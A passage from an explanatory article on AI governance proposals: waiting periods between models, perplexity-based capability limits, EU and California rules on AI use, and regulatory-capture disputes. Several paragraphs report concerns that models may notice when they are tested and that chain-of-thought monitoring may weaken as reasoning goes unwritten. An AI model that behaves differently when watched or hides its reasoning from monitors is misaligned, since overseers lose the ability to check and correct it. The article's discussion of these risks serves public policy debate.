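w + (180 − w)/k days

| Wait | New model doubles research speed | New model makes research ten times as fast |
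|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

A 14-day wait delays a company by only a week if the new model doubles its speed. When AI does most of the research, the 90-day wait makes the next model take more than five times as long. The rule therefore slows development most when a new model would speed it up most, which is what Amodei wants.

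But every figure in the table is below 180 days, so development still gets faster under each of these waits. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, made this objection, telling TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". A wait also becomes less effective once a very fast model has completed it. If that model needs only 18 days to build a successor, it could build five more during the first successor's 90-day wait. The agency would have to extend the wait or limit what older models may do.

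The rule also needs careful definitions. A company could split one large advance into several small ones, none of which counted as a "much more capable" model. It could also label work as safety research even if the results made its next model stronger, as better methods for training a model to follow instructions often do. The evaluators would have to understand the research well enough to object.

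Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI could bring great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. The worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he wouldn't, his case against pausing depends on the benefits and on his confidence in safety, and he has given little evidence for that confidence.

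### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and companies could pass each capability threshold only after showing adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman want limits "even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI", because a system far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Most other proposals for restraint address the risk that AI will disobey.

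Suppose an AI system perfectly aligned with the public's interests advises a health minister to close a third of the country's hospitals, for reasons that are correct but too complicated for any person to follow. The minister can accept or refuse the advice, but can't correct it or weigh it against other aims. If the system's advice keeps turning out well, ministers will stop refusing it, and the system will be governing in practice. Defenders of such a system can answer that ministers already rely on scientists whose work they don't understand, but other scientists can check that work, while only another AI could check the system's reasoning.

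Narayanan and Kapoor doubt there would be anything for such a limit to apply to. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent and expect people and organisations to stay in control of advanced AI. If they are right, the limit would do little good and could keep useful systems off the market. The weakest part of OpenAI's proposal is its method of measuring how far AI has got ahead of people, and the whole proposal depends on that method.

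#### Measuring ability with perplexity

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next one. If it gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

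and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which means that it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Lower scores are better, so a limit on ability would stop companies from going below a certain score.

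In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the scores of the company's models on its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them, and current ways of checking their alignment to work less well.

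He therefore wants companies to agree on a first limit, and not to pass it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour much better. Developers now monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman's warning that this method may become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki gives a replacement for the method as an example of a milestone that would let companies go past the limit.

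Companies can't yet compare their perplexity scores fairly, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1/16. One splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. The other splits it into four tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. The second looks much better, although both predicted the word equally well.

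Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests measuring bits per byte instead, which divides by the length of the text rather than the number of tokens. In the example, each model needs 4 bits to predict 12 letters, so both score a third of a bit per letter.

The choice of text also affects the score. A model will do better on computer code if its developer trained it on a lot of code, and better still if the training data included the test itself. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable because Microsoft has access to OpenAI's test and uses the same tokens. Comparing other rivals' models would require a shared test kept secret from all of them, and perhaps an independent body to run it.

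Even a fair comparison would miss much of what makes a model dangerous. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining, but developers then use reinforcement learning and other methods to make the model better at reasoning and acting. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and could do far more. A limit just below GPT-4's score would hardly have affected GPT-5.2. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't show that a model is accurate.

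Pachocki accepts most of these weaknesses and wants to combine perplexity with other tests. Perplexity is more useful as an early warning than as the only limit. A company can measure it during pretraining, before anyone knows what the model can do, and a sudden improvement would be a good reason to test the model thoroughly. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

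### Limits on use

Governments have gone further in limiting how AI is used. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

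This duty was due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. A new law postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards weren't ready. That is a reasonable justification, since companies can't easily meet a requirement that nobody has spelled out. But the delay also gives employers 16 more months to build these systems into their work, and removing a system that staff depend on is harder than refusing to buy it.

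California bans employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar rule in October 2025. The ban is narrower than the EU's duty and easier to understand, and it still lets employers use AI to gather information about staff. How well it protects workers depends on what counts as a human decision. A manager who approves the AI's choice in a minute, like the caseworker with 72 seconds for each claim, could satisfy the wording without giving the worker a real hearing.

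Both rules address the harms of delegating particular decisions to AI, and they would work just as well if AI stopped improving. Neither limits how capable AI becomes, and neither would do anything about an accident inside an AI company. Addressing unfair dismissals and addressing the risk of extinction therefore require different laws, and passing one is no reason to reject the other.

### Would the rules serve the companies that ask for them?

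David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve itself. On this view, Anthropic frightens the public so that governments will pass rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't. After the September 2026 essay, Sacks argued that if Amodei really believed frontier AI could end humanity, he shouldn't be running Anthropic.

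President Trump dismissed the same essay with a different argument. According to WLRN, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. The two criticisms conflict, because the same rules can't both ruin the leading companies and protect them from competition. Strict rules might ruin them and lenient rules might protect them, so the details of the rules matter more than who proposed them. Trump does accept some safeguards. In September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that supports internal controls and outside auditors.

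In June 2025, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that people should develop it in the open if they want it to be safe. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh, Huang was the one who dissented in September 2026 when other industry leaders backed Amodei. Outside researchers can find faults in an open model that its developer missed, but if they find a dangerous one, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, so Huang has as much of a financial interest in the outcome as Amodei does.

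Amodei's principles would partly protect against the kind of capture Sacks describes. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up building a product on an existing model would be exempt. They would still burden new companies trying to catch up and anyone who wanted to publish the weights of a frontier model.

Companies can also capture regulation by making it too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case approval could let companies carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

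Anthropic's lobbying gives this worry some support. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes a bill that the company promoted in October. The government could block a model's release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, and only after the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge. Amodei's essay, published a month later, proposes letting the authorities stop training and internal use as well. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who likes the essay, says the October bill is the only federal one Anthropic has supported, and predicts that the company will keep opposing strong ones. Its response to a bill based on the five principles would test his prediction.

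Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts it is strong enough. He says leading companies already test their models, so requiring tests would change little unless a bad result has consequences. He also says companies haven't given their embedded evaluators the full access that employees have, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Representative Ro Khanna goes further in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). He wants to ban self-improving AI and make developers criminally liable for illegal acts by their systems.

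The elections of November 2026 made a federal law more likely, but Trump can still veto it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Voters of both parties are more cautious than the president, and four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

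Wiblin thinks the parties could agree more easily on security. Members of both want to stop China from stealing the weights of American models, and Congress could require companies to prevent such theft before they train more powerful ones. Politicians who reject a pause might vote for this requirement, even though any company that couldn't meet it would have to stop training until it could.
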